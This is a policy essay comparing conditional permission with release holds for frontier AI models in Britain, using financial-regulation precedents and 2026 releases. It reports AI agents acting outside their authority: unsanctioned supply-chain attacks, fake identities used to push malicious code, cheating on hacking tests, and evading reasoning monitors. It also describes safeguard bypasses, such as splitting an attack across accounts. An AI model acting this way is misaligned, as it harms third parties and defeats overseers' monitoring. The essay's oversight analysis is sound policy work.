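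A better starting point may be the FCA's condition on effective supervision. The regulator would consent if the developer showed that it could prevent, detect and stop listed serious harms for the users and form of release it proposed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this approach. It assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and it recommends starting with principles and adding rules as knowledge improves. It also says that principles cost more to enforce and give developers less certainty.

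Under this test, someone must still decide how often a safeguard may fail. In OpenAI's tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model. Other safeguards would catch some of the remaining 8.5%. A regulator could reasonably call that result excellent or inadequate, and the financial cases don't help it choose.

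### Assessors for each release

Licensed assessors would sign off AI releases in the way that approvers sign off advertisements. As with approvers, the regulator could limit each licence to the subjects an assessor understood, so a firm that was good only at testing for cyberattacks could not sign off a model's safeguards against biological weapons. The assessor would also have to tell the regulator quickly if it lost confidence in a release. The seven days the FCA allows approvers would be too long for a hosted model with millions of users.

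An assessor would depend on its clients more than an approver does in finance. An approver can find new customers among thousands of businesses, but an assessor would have only a handful of frontier developers as potential clients, and losing one could ruin it. The regulator should therefore choose the assessor and set the fee, and the developer should pay it. The FCA can already choose the expert for a section 166 review and make the firm pay.

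Someone would also have to create this industry. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, academia and civil society, suggests that the government could commit in advance to buying assessments.

Independent tests can produce different results from the developer's own. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" because it was much better than its predecessor at staying within the limits of a task. Twenty-five days after the release, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results could be correct, because the tests were different, but a regulator would have wanted the institute's finding before the release.

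Testing a model is also more dangerous than reading an advertisement. Even at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation of hacking ability. An assessor's licence would have to cover the security of its laboratory as well as the skill of its staff.

### Conditions that developers already apply

Developers staged or restricted many of their strongest releases in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to selected technology and security firms (Nolan, 2026). By June, the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*). OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

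In June the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Around 20 companies got access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objects that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

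On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, the top level on its own scale (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then launched it on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got access first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Use of the model for advanced security work remained limited to a small group of testers.

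These releases show that vetting users, monitoring them and withholding weights are practical. A regulator could make such measures legal conditions, each with its own evidence and reasons for change.

| Condition | Evidence that the developer complies | Reason to relax it | Reason to tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted users | Customer records, and fake applications from the assessor | Two months without serious misuse, and safeguards that pass a new test | A vetted user shares its access with others |
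| Rate limits | Usage records, with test accounts that try to exceed the limit | Defenders need more, and nobody has used the model to scan systems in bulk | One account probes thousands of systems |
| Logging for 30 days | The assessor asks for records of sessions that it ran itself | Automatic monitoring works as well without stored conversations | Investigators of an attack find that the records have gone |
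| Incident reports within 24 hours | Comparison with reports from users and AISI | Many reports concern trivial bypasses | A report arrives late or never |
| No open weights | Security audits and records of staff access | Open models with the same ability are already common | Someone steals the weights or tries to |

Some of this evidence would be stronger than the documents the PRA accepted from the Bank of London, because the assessor could create it directly. If the assessor ran 50 suspicious sessions under false names and the developer's logs recorded only 30 of them, the regulator would know that the logs were unreliable.

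The wording of a condition would matter too. In August, OpenAI offered approved defenders two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed some of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that it answered only 2% of advanced hacking requests in testing, against 1.5% for the ordinary version. The model available through Red answered 95%. A regulator who knew only that Blue had fewer safeguards might have assumed that its users could do far more than the public. A condition that set a maximum response rate for each group of users would be more precise than one that mentioned "appropriate safeguards".

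Developers can also make exceptions to their own conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. It is preparing a system that would run the checks on customers' own computers. Until that is ready, some security customers can keep their existing agreements that Anthropic will store none of their data. There may be good commercial and privacy reasons for this, but under a legal permission Anthropic would have to ask the regulator first.

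Logs may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can automatically stop a task. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The regulator would need to check periodically that the monitoring still worked.

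The rate limits are the least tested of these conditions. Anthropic's weekly usage limits on Fable 5 show that a developer can count and cap use, but they seem intended to ration computing power. The ban on open weights might be useful only for a while, because the best open models are just months behind closed ones at hacking, but the delay could still give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems. The regulator should probably review that condition every few months.

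### The clock and the pace of releases

The 60 working days allowed for assessing a buyer would be too long for most models. If that period had begun when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it would have ended 84 calendar days later, on 1 September, the day the company released Fable 5.1 (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic's other two gaps between major releases from April to November were shorter, at 63 and 69 days. OpenAI left 69 days between the GPT-5.6 preview and Astra, and 75 between Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

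A deadline is only a maximum. The median buyer of a financial firm gets an answer in 41 calendar days, which would have fitted into each of those gaps. Events in 2026 suggest that testers can finish in less than twelve weeks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its critical threshold 25 days after it began to suspect so. The US government approved limited access to Mythos 5 after two weeks and lifted its restrictions on both models after 18 days. Under its June order, the government would get up to 30 days of access before a model goes to trusted partners.

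A British law might therefore allow ten working days to decide on release to vetted users and 30 working days (six weeks) to decide on release to the public. Developers could give notice before finishing their own safety work, so that the decision period overlapped with it.

Even six weeks would not work for every new version. The software release tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The last two were 12 days apart.

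Developers sometimes change a model without renaming it. In February, OpenAI altered the style of GPT-5.2 Instant but kept the name. OpenAI's *Changelog* also lists "daybreak-blue-latest", a name through which approved defenders can reach its models. If the regulator gave permission to a name like that, the developer could presumably put a new model behind it without asking the regulator.

The law would need to define a material change without relying on model names. A developer might have to give notice if it trained a new underlying model, offered an existing one to a wider group, weakened a safeguard or published the weights. The assessor would run a standard set of tests on all other updates. If the model's hacking score had risen by more than a set amount since the regulator last examined the model, the update would need approval too. Measuring from the last examination would stop a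 developer from avoiding approval by splitting a large change into small steps. Similarly, the buyer of a firm must count the shares it already owns.

Developers should be free to strengthen safeguards without waiting for the regulator's consent. Anthropic trained a new filter in about two weeks in June, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. A rule that delayed the repair would have helped only the attackers. But the filter also blocked more harmless requests, and Anthropic would need consent to loosen it if doing so let through a greater number of dangerous requests.

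### One release from notice to approval

Suppose a developer in Denver already has a British permission. Its new model, which runs only on the developer's computers, has broken into seven of 20 well-defended practice networks without human help. The company wants to offer the full model to security teams and a version with safeguards to everyone.

The notice reaches the regulator on a Monday, with the test results and a proposed set of conditions. AISI and an assessor chosen by the regulator get access the same day. On Wednesday the regulator confirms that the notice is complete, and that Wednesday counts as day 1.

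The testers spend the first few days with the safeguards switched off to find out what the model can do. Then they switch them on and try to get round them. On day 6 the assessor succeeds by dividing an attack into innocent-looking requests from several accounts. The regulator asks the company how it will prevent this and pauses the review period. Four working days later, the company proposes to link accounts that share payment details, and the review period resumes.

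On day 10, three weeks after the notice arrived, the regulator allows the company to supply the model to 60 vetted security teams in Britain, subject to all five conditions in the table above. It has not decided whether the company may supply the model to the public.

The teams start to find flaws in hospital software. On day 17 the company's logs show that one team's account is active on a network that was not in its application. The company reports this within 24 hours, and the user turns out to be a subcontractor. The regulator tells the company to vet the subcontractor and takes no action against the other 59 teams.

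The assessor repeats its attack on day 26. The attack succeeded 31 times in 400 attempts before the repair, and now it succeeds once. The law sets no pass mark, so the regulator must use its judgement. AISI advises that the one successful attempt produced nothing that older public models could not. On day 28 the regulator approves the public version, with a low rate limit for new accounts, and publishes its reasons. If the regulator had missed the day 30 deadline, the security teams would have kept their access, but the public would have had to wait.

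Three months later, a researcher publishes a new bypass. If it works on only one kind of task and adds little to what existing tools can do, the regulator gives the company a week to fix it. If it unlocks the model's full hacking ability, the regulator suspends the public version that afternoon. The company then asks to publish the weights, which requires a new notice. The regulator refuses because it could not withdraw its consent once the weights were public.

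The example depends on the Denver company wanting British customers. It could instead block British users, who would lose a useful model, although some would probably reach it through foreign accounts. The US government could also forbid the company to share the model with AISI, which would leave the notice incomplete, so the review period would not start. For a time in September, the White House asked American developers not to share their models with AISI.

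Conditions on an overseas service also have to rely on facts its operator can check. The American order in June applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A British regulator should base its conditions on information the developer already has, such as the customer's billing address.

### Whether AISI should decide or only advise

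AISI would test models under any version of this design. Parliament would have to choose whether AISI also made the decisions or passed its findings to a separate regulator, the option the Joint Committee on Human Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute would prefer.

The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper argues that AISI should not become a regulator. It recommends that Parliament make AISI an independent technical body with its own legal basis, like the UK's National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner. Developers share information with AISI partly because it cannot punish them. If it could, they might tell it only what the law required.

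AISI might also find it awkward to judge its own work. If it had approved a model in March and found a serious flaw in May, publishing the flaw would embarrass it. A separate regulator could also investigate when AISI's testing went wrong, as it did in 2026.

On the other side, AISI has most of the expertise. When the paper appeared, the government had planned £400 million for AISI by the end of the decade and had given existing regulators £10 million to build their AI skills. A new regulator would have to hire from the same small pool or rely on AISI's summaries. The FCA's failures over London Capital & Finance show how easily a warning can get lost between teams, even inside one organisation. Each handover would also use up part of the ten days allowed.

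The argument about trust is weaker than it was. Good relations with developers did not protect AISI's access in September 2026, when the White House intervened. And if a separate regulator nearly always followed AISI's advice, developers would soon treat AISI as the real decision-maker and become just as guarded. The paper was also written when its contributors thought frontier models posed limited risks to national security and disagreed about whether a new regulator was urgent.

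AISI should probably advise the regulator, provided that Parliament gives AISI a legal right to test each model and requires the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the advice. Developers could then challenge a decision without AISI's scientists having to defend it, and AISI could say publicly that the regulator had made a mistake. This arrangement would fail if the regulator had too few technical staff to understand the advice. In that case, it would be better to give AISI the power to decide openly, along with the lawyers and case officers it would need.

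## Permission with conditions compared with a hold

A British permission system for frontier models would need licensed assessors, usage logs, vetted customers and a regulator that could decide within weeks. A hold needs far less, because the regulator only has to order the developer to wait and check that it does. The extra work is worthwhile only if conditions usually lead to better results than a hold.

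### The case for conditions

Academics call a gateway for products "approval regulation". *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes it for frontier AI in the United States, describes a system in which a firm cannot legally sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The plan borrows mainly from American aircraft certification. It would attach legal conditions to the use of each approved model, so conditional approval is not unique to finance.

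One argument for conditions is that they avoid needless delay, a common complaint about any approval system. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that models such as Mythos raise legitimate worries about hacking, but considers government approval the wrong response. Conditions partly address the complaint about delay, because a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone may be safe enough to release to some people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may call for different forms of release, such as gradual release or hosted access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that if a model did badly in tests, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

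Conditions can also deal with one bad feature of a useful product. According to Parallel Parliament, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in May 2026 that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. A regulator with the power to set conditions could have made the company restrict images of real people while the rest of the service kept running, whereas a regulator with only a hold would have had to withdraw the whole chatbot.

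But a condition does not always save time. The FCA's condition on the Link Group takeover had much the same effect as a refusal.

Another argument, that regulators learn from watching people use a model, holds for accidents and ordinary usefulness but much less for deliberate misuse. Suppose a regulator lets 60 vetted security teams use a model and none of them misuses it. At 95% confidence, the true rate of misuse among such teams could still be almost 5%. The result is even weaker evidence about the public, because the people most likely to misuse the model would have failed the vetting.

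The last argument is that a regulator will act sooner if it has a milder option than a complete stop. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. According to Parallel Parliament, the speaker wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent launches. Even with that power, AISI might have hesitated to block a major product over a flaw that the developer could perhaps repair in a fortnight, and would have found it easier to require the repair.

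The financial evidence for this last argument is mixed. The FCA had the mild powers it needed to restrict London Capital & Finance more than two years before it did, but it restricted Binance's British approver within two days of the new advertising rules. The American government imposed something close to a hold on Anthropic three days after a launch. A milder power makes it easier to act on a warning, but someone still has to notice it.

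### A comparison with invented numbers

The choice between permission with conditions and a hold depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous and how much of the danger the conditions would contain. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that releasing a model without restrictions for three months would bring the public 9 units of benefit, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw that would cause 100 units of harm. Releasing it with conditions would keep 90% of the benefit and prevent 80% of the harm. Under a hold, nobody uses the model, so there is no benefit and no harm.

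On average, full release brings a benefit of 9 and a harm of 10 (10% of 100), for a net result of −1. Conditional release brings a benefit of 8.1 and an average harm of 2, for a net result of 6.1. The hold scores 0, so conditional release has the best result.

If the chance of a flaw is 50%, the average harm under conditions rises to 10 and the result falls to −1.9, so the hold is better. The hold is also better if the chance returns to 10% but the conditions prevent no harm, which is roughly what happens when a developer publishes the weights.

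| | 10% chance of a flaw | 50% chance of a flaw | 10% chance, and conditions prevent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −1 | −41 | −1 |
| Conditions | 6.1 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditions beat a hold whenever the benefit they keep is larger than the average harm they let through. If *p* is the chance of a flaw and *e* is the share of the harm that conditions prevent, this means:

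8.1 > 100 × *p* × (1 − *e*)

If conditions prevent 80% of the harm (*e*), they are better than a hold until the chance of a flaw (*p*) reaches 40.5%. If *p* is 10%, they are better as long as *e* is above 19%. Full release is the best of the three options only if *p* is below about 1.1%.

Permission with conditions scores higher than a hold over a wide range here, partly because the harm from the flaw is set at 100. If the harm were 1,000, conditions would score −11.9 even at a 10% chance, and the regulator should choose the hold.

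### What the numbers leave out

The hold scores 0 in the table because the calculation stops after three months. In practice, testers would use those months to look for flaws, and the developer could then release a safer model. If the chance of a flaw is 30% and testers would find and repair every flaw during a hold, the hold scores 0 for the first three months and 9 for the next three. Conditions score 2.1 in each period, or 4.2 in total, if nobody learns anything from them. The hold is therefore much better over six months, although the table's three-month calculation would favour conditions at 30%.

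On these assumptions, the hold becomes the better choice once the chance of a flaw passes 18%, down from 40.5%. The assumptions strongly favour the hold, because in practice testers never find everything and a regulator would also learn something from vetted users. The true threshold would usually lie between the two figures, unless real use revealed more than testing did.

A hold also carries risk, because testing can cause harm. eWeek reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs over four days in July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent created false online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The hold also keeps the best defensive tool from British hospitals while criminals can attack with whatever other models are available.

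The 80% figure is also doubtful. Regulators write conditions against the dangers they have thought of, so conditions are likely to work worst against dangers nobody foresaw, which might also do the most damage.

Some harms are so bad that no benefit could make up for them. If a flaw could help someone start a pandemic, it makes little sense to weigh the deaths against the time office workers saved, especially as the victims may never have used the model. A regulator could therefore first set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster. If the maximum were 1% and conditions stopped a disaster four times in five, an original chance of 10% would fall to 2%, which is still too high. The regulator would have to choose the hold, even though conditions scored 6.1 in the table.

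### Once the weights are public

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it. By the time they had recovered the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died, according to *Certified Safe*. The FDA was able to finish the recall because the company had made a limited number of bottles.

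Published weights have no such limit, and any conditions a regulator attaches after publication apply only to the developer, which no longer controls the copies. The regulator can affect the copies only through conditions it sets before publication, such as requiring the developer to remove dangerous biology papers from the training data.

It is therefore best to host the model first and consider publishing it later. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and three months of hosted use would expose seven in ten such flaws. If none has appeared by then, the chance has fallen to about 3%. Publishing the model would still be risky, since people would go on using the copies for years, but much less risky than publishing it on the first day.

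*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats training a model, releasing its weights and giving access through a hosted service as separate points at which a government could require approval. A regulator could combine the two tools by letting a developer offer a hosted service under conditions while keeping a hold on release of the weights.

Neither tool would do much to control weights published abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to restrict after release. A British regulator could at most forbid British companies to offer services built on a particular model.

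### Weak conditions in place of refusals

A regulator that can grant conditional approval may grant it too often. Developers will press for consent, ministers will want investment, and customers will want the product. Approval with mild conditions looks like a reasonable compromise, even when the regulator should refuse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all dangerous-looking models have a 10% chance of a flaw and half have a 50% chance, and the regulator cannot tell which is which. Compared with always imposing a hold, always choosing conditions gains 6.1 on each safer model and loses 1.9 on each riskier one, so it does much better overall. The hold would be better only if more than about three-quarters of the models were of the riskier kind. But this result depends on adding gains and losses together, so it does not justify always choosing conditions if one of those losses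 could be a pandemic.

Pressure can weaken a hold too. If a regulator with no middle option gives way, the model goes from completely blocked to completely free.

The old rule on buying financial firms suggests a partial remedy. Until 2023 the FCA could usually impose conditions on a buyer only if it would otherwise have objected, so it had to explain what was wrong with the purchase. A similar rule could require an AI regulator to write down, before discussing any conditions, whether it would refuse the release without them and what test result would make it refuse even with them. Officials could still give in to pressure, but Parliament could see that they had changed their minds.

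The opposite danger is that a government will use its power too harshly against companies it dislikes for political reasons. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank in Washington, warns that an American approval system would probably do this, and sees a particular risk with AI because people use it to express themselves. Conditions make such favouritism easier to hide, because two developers with similar models might get different terms that each look reasonable on their own.

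But the same danger exists without a formal approval system. The Cato Institute complains that the industry had no clear public standard for what made a model safe or dangerous when an American order led Anthropic to shut down its models in June. Sexton (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the White House decides case by case because vetting is voluntary, and that Congress should make it mandatory. A statute that required published reasons and provided a quick right of appeal would at least give companies a basis for challenging decisions.

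### Tests that cannot support precise conditions

*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator draw up a list of requirements for each model and that the developer design an experiment to test each requirement. The paper names both steps among its main obstacles. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for release, or how to design reliable experiments to test them all. The American aviation regulator can do this for aircraft because engineers have spent a century learning how aircraft fail.

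The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* is more pessimistic. It argues that developers with full access to their models cannot predict or eliminate false answers, so it is unclear how a government could certify a model as safe. Sexton also puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI, at $15 million and thinks this is too small for systematic testing.

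Even a careful test may measure the wrong thing. In its July tests, AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could achieve. According to eWeek, a law on testing would also have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and permission to act.

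These are good reasons to distrust finely tuned conditions, such as a rule that a model may answer no more than 2% of dangerous requests. They are weaker reasons to distrust simple conditions, because a regulator does not need an advanced test to check that a developer has kept its weights private or that it supplies the model to only 60 named organisations.

Poor tests are also a problem for a hold, because the regulator needs evidence to decide when to lift it. Without good tests, the hold must end on an arbitrary date or continue indefinitely. A short hold can still make sense while testers build the test they need. After that, the regulator has to judge the model on imperfect evidence, and simple conditions limit the damage if it judges wrongly.

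### False reassurance

Approval can make people trust a product more than they should, as it did with customers of London Capital & Finance. AEI says that certifying AI models as safe could reduce some risks but would give people "at most a false sense of security".

Political scientists have studied when this trust is justified. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, built a mathematical model of a market in which a regulator must approve each product before anyone can sell it, to find out whether approval changes consumers' beliefs about products as well as the products themselves. They reasoned that an approval rule keeps out some of the worst products and makes firms provide evidence about the rest, so consumers face less uncertainty and are willing to buy more.

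In this theory the extra confidence is justified because the regulator bases its decision on experiments that are observable, unbiased and impossible to anticipate. Tests of frontier models often fall short of this. AISI has caught models cheating in its hacking tests, and a developer that knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass. Approval based on such tests may raise public confidence without making the public much safer.

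Conditions could reduce the problem if the regulator described them clearly. Customers who read that a model is "permitted for vetted security teams until March" can tell that the regulator still has doubts. When a regulator lifts a hold, people may reasonably conclude that it has no doubts left. But many users will never read the regulator's notices, so the regulator should also stop developers from using its approval as a selling point.

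### The advantage of large firms

Testing, record-keeping and legal advice cost money. AEI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can bear these costs much more easily than a start-up. It says economists were therefore less surprised than most when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing system in 2023. In Britain, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in early 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, meaning that the largest companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. The lawyers' group SCL summarises the committee's report in *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

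The objection is weaker for frontier models than for most products, provided that the law covers only frontier models. In 2024 the most capable models already cost over $100 million to train, according to *Certified Safe*, so a company that can build one can probably afford an assessor. But if Parliament defined frontier models by a level of ability and never raised it, start-ups using cheaper methods would reach that level within a few years and would need permission for models that no longer worried anyone.

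A hold can be harder on small firms than conditions are. A large developer can keep selling its older products while it waits, but a start-up with only one model has nothing to sell. With conditional permission, the start-up could at least earn money from vetted customers.

A condition that bans publishing a model's weights would clearly favour the largest companies. It would protect developers that sell hosted models from competitors that give theirs away, and would hurt the small firms that build on free models. The regulator should have to show that the danger of a particular model justifies the ban, and it should not let developers that sell hosted models decide whether to impose it through an industry committee.

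### The risk of losing access

British ministers are most worried that legislation could cut Britain off from frontier models. On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that legislation would be a problem if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release, and said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

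*UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds would rather prepare for incidents, work with other countries and build up British AI companies. This sounds firmer than the position in September, when Narayan wrote that the government was still considering every possible intervention. The day before the interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called on developers to allow independent testing of their most powerful models before release.

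Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, writes that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. That would be a serious loss, because the government would want to learn of dangerous capabilities before criminals could use the tools. AISI found, for example, that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, at least for hosted services, but this does not fully answer Reynolds, who is worried about what developers would do after Parliament had set its terms.

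Developers already delay or withhold some models in Britain, which has no such law, and they delay or withhold more in the European Union. They still released most models in the EU on the same schedule as in the United States. This suggests that large markets can regulate AI without losing access to most models, though Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would give up less by leaving.

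If a developer refused to release one model in Britain because of the conditions, the effect would be much the same as a hold. British users would lose the benefit, and attackers abroad could still use the model against them. The fear of losing access is therefore a weak reason to prefer a hold to conditions. It is a better reason to have neither, especially if an offended developer might withdraw all its models, including those that needed no conditions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Only part of that would depend on the newest models, but even a small part would be a lot of money.

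The voluntary system does not guarantee access either. In 2024 a committee of MPs was concerned by suggestions that AISI could not access some developers' models before release, according to WiredGov. In September 2026 the institute went 17 days without new American models, which showed the same weakness. However, a legal duty would not have changed the White House's position and might have made the dispute worse.

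Developers would have little to gain by leaving if Parliament started with conditions they already apply to themselves and accepted American test results where the tests measure the same thing. Britain could also wait for other countries to agree to similar rules, which is roughly the government's plan for the G20, but it would have no power over releases in the meantime.

Some Americans want to avoid the problem by keeping tests voluntary. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discusses a scheme by Frazier and Ball under which developers would let government testers "kick the tires" of new models. Britain already has a similar arrangement through AISI. The arrangement works well when the developer agrees with the testers, or at least wants to stay on good terms with them.

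### When each tool fits

Conditions are better than a hold when a hosted model's main dangers are known, the developer can identify its users, and someone can detect misuse early enough to limit the damage. A model that finds flaws in software often meets these criteria. Its users need it urgently, a security team can patch a system after an attack, and the developer can cut off an account within minutes.

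A hold is better when the regulator does not yet understand what a model can do, or when a single misuse could kill a great many people. A company that wants to publish the weights of a model with dangerous new abilities should also expect a hold, because the regulator could not undo a mistaken release. A developer that has falsified its logs should expect one too, because conditions depend on honest records.

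The choice between conditions and a hold also depends on the regulator's capacity. A regulator with 200 skilled staff could monitor several conditional releases at once. If it had only ten, it could not monitor them properly, and a few well-chosen holds would protect the public better than a long list of conditions that nobody checked.

### Why permission still needs a power to stop

A permission system starts with a hold, since the developer is not allowed to release the model until the regulator agrees. Problems that arise after approval are harder to deal with. A researcher may find that a safeguard no longer works, or the developer may ignore a condition. If the regulator can only impose a fine months later, a rich company may pay it and carry on.

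An AI regulator would need the FCA's power to impose a restriction at once and hear the arguments afterwards. It would seldom have to use this power if developers believed it was willing to, because most would accept a reasonable condition rather than lose the whole service. A power to stop a service would also settle who decides when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The power to issue stop orders also needs limits. The regulator should have to give written reasons on the day it issues an order. The order could expire after 28 days unless the regulator renewed it with fresh evidence, so that an emergency measure didn't become a permanent ban through neglect.
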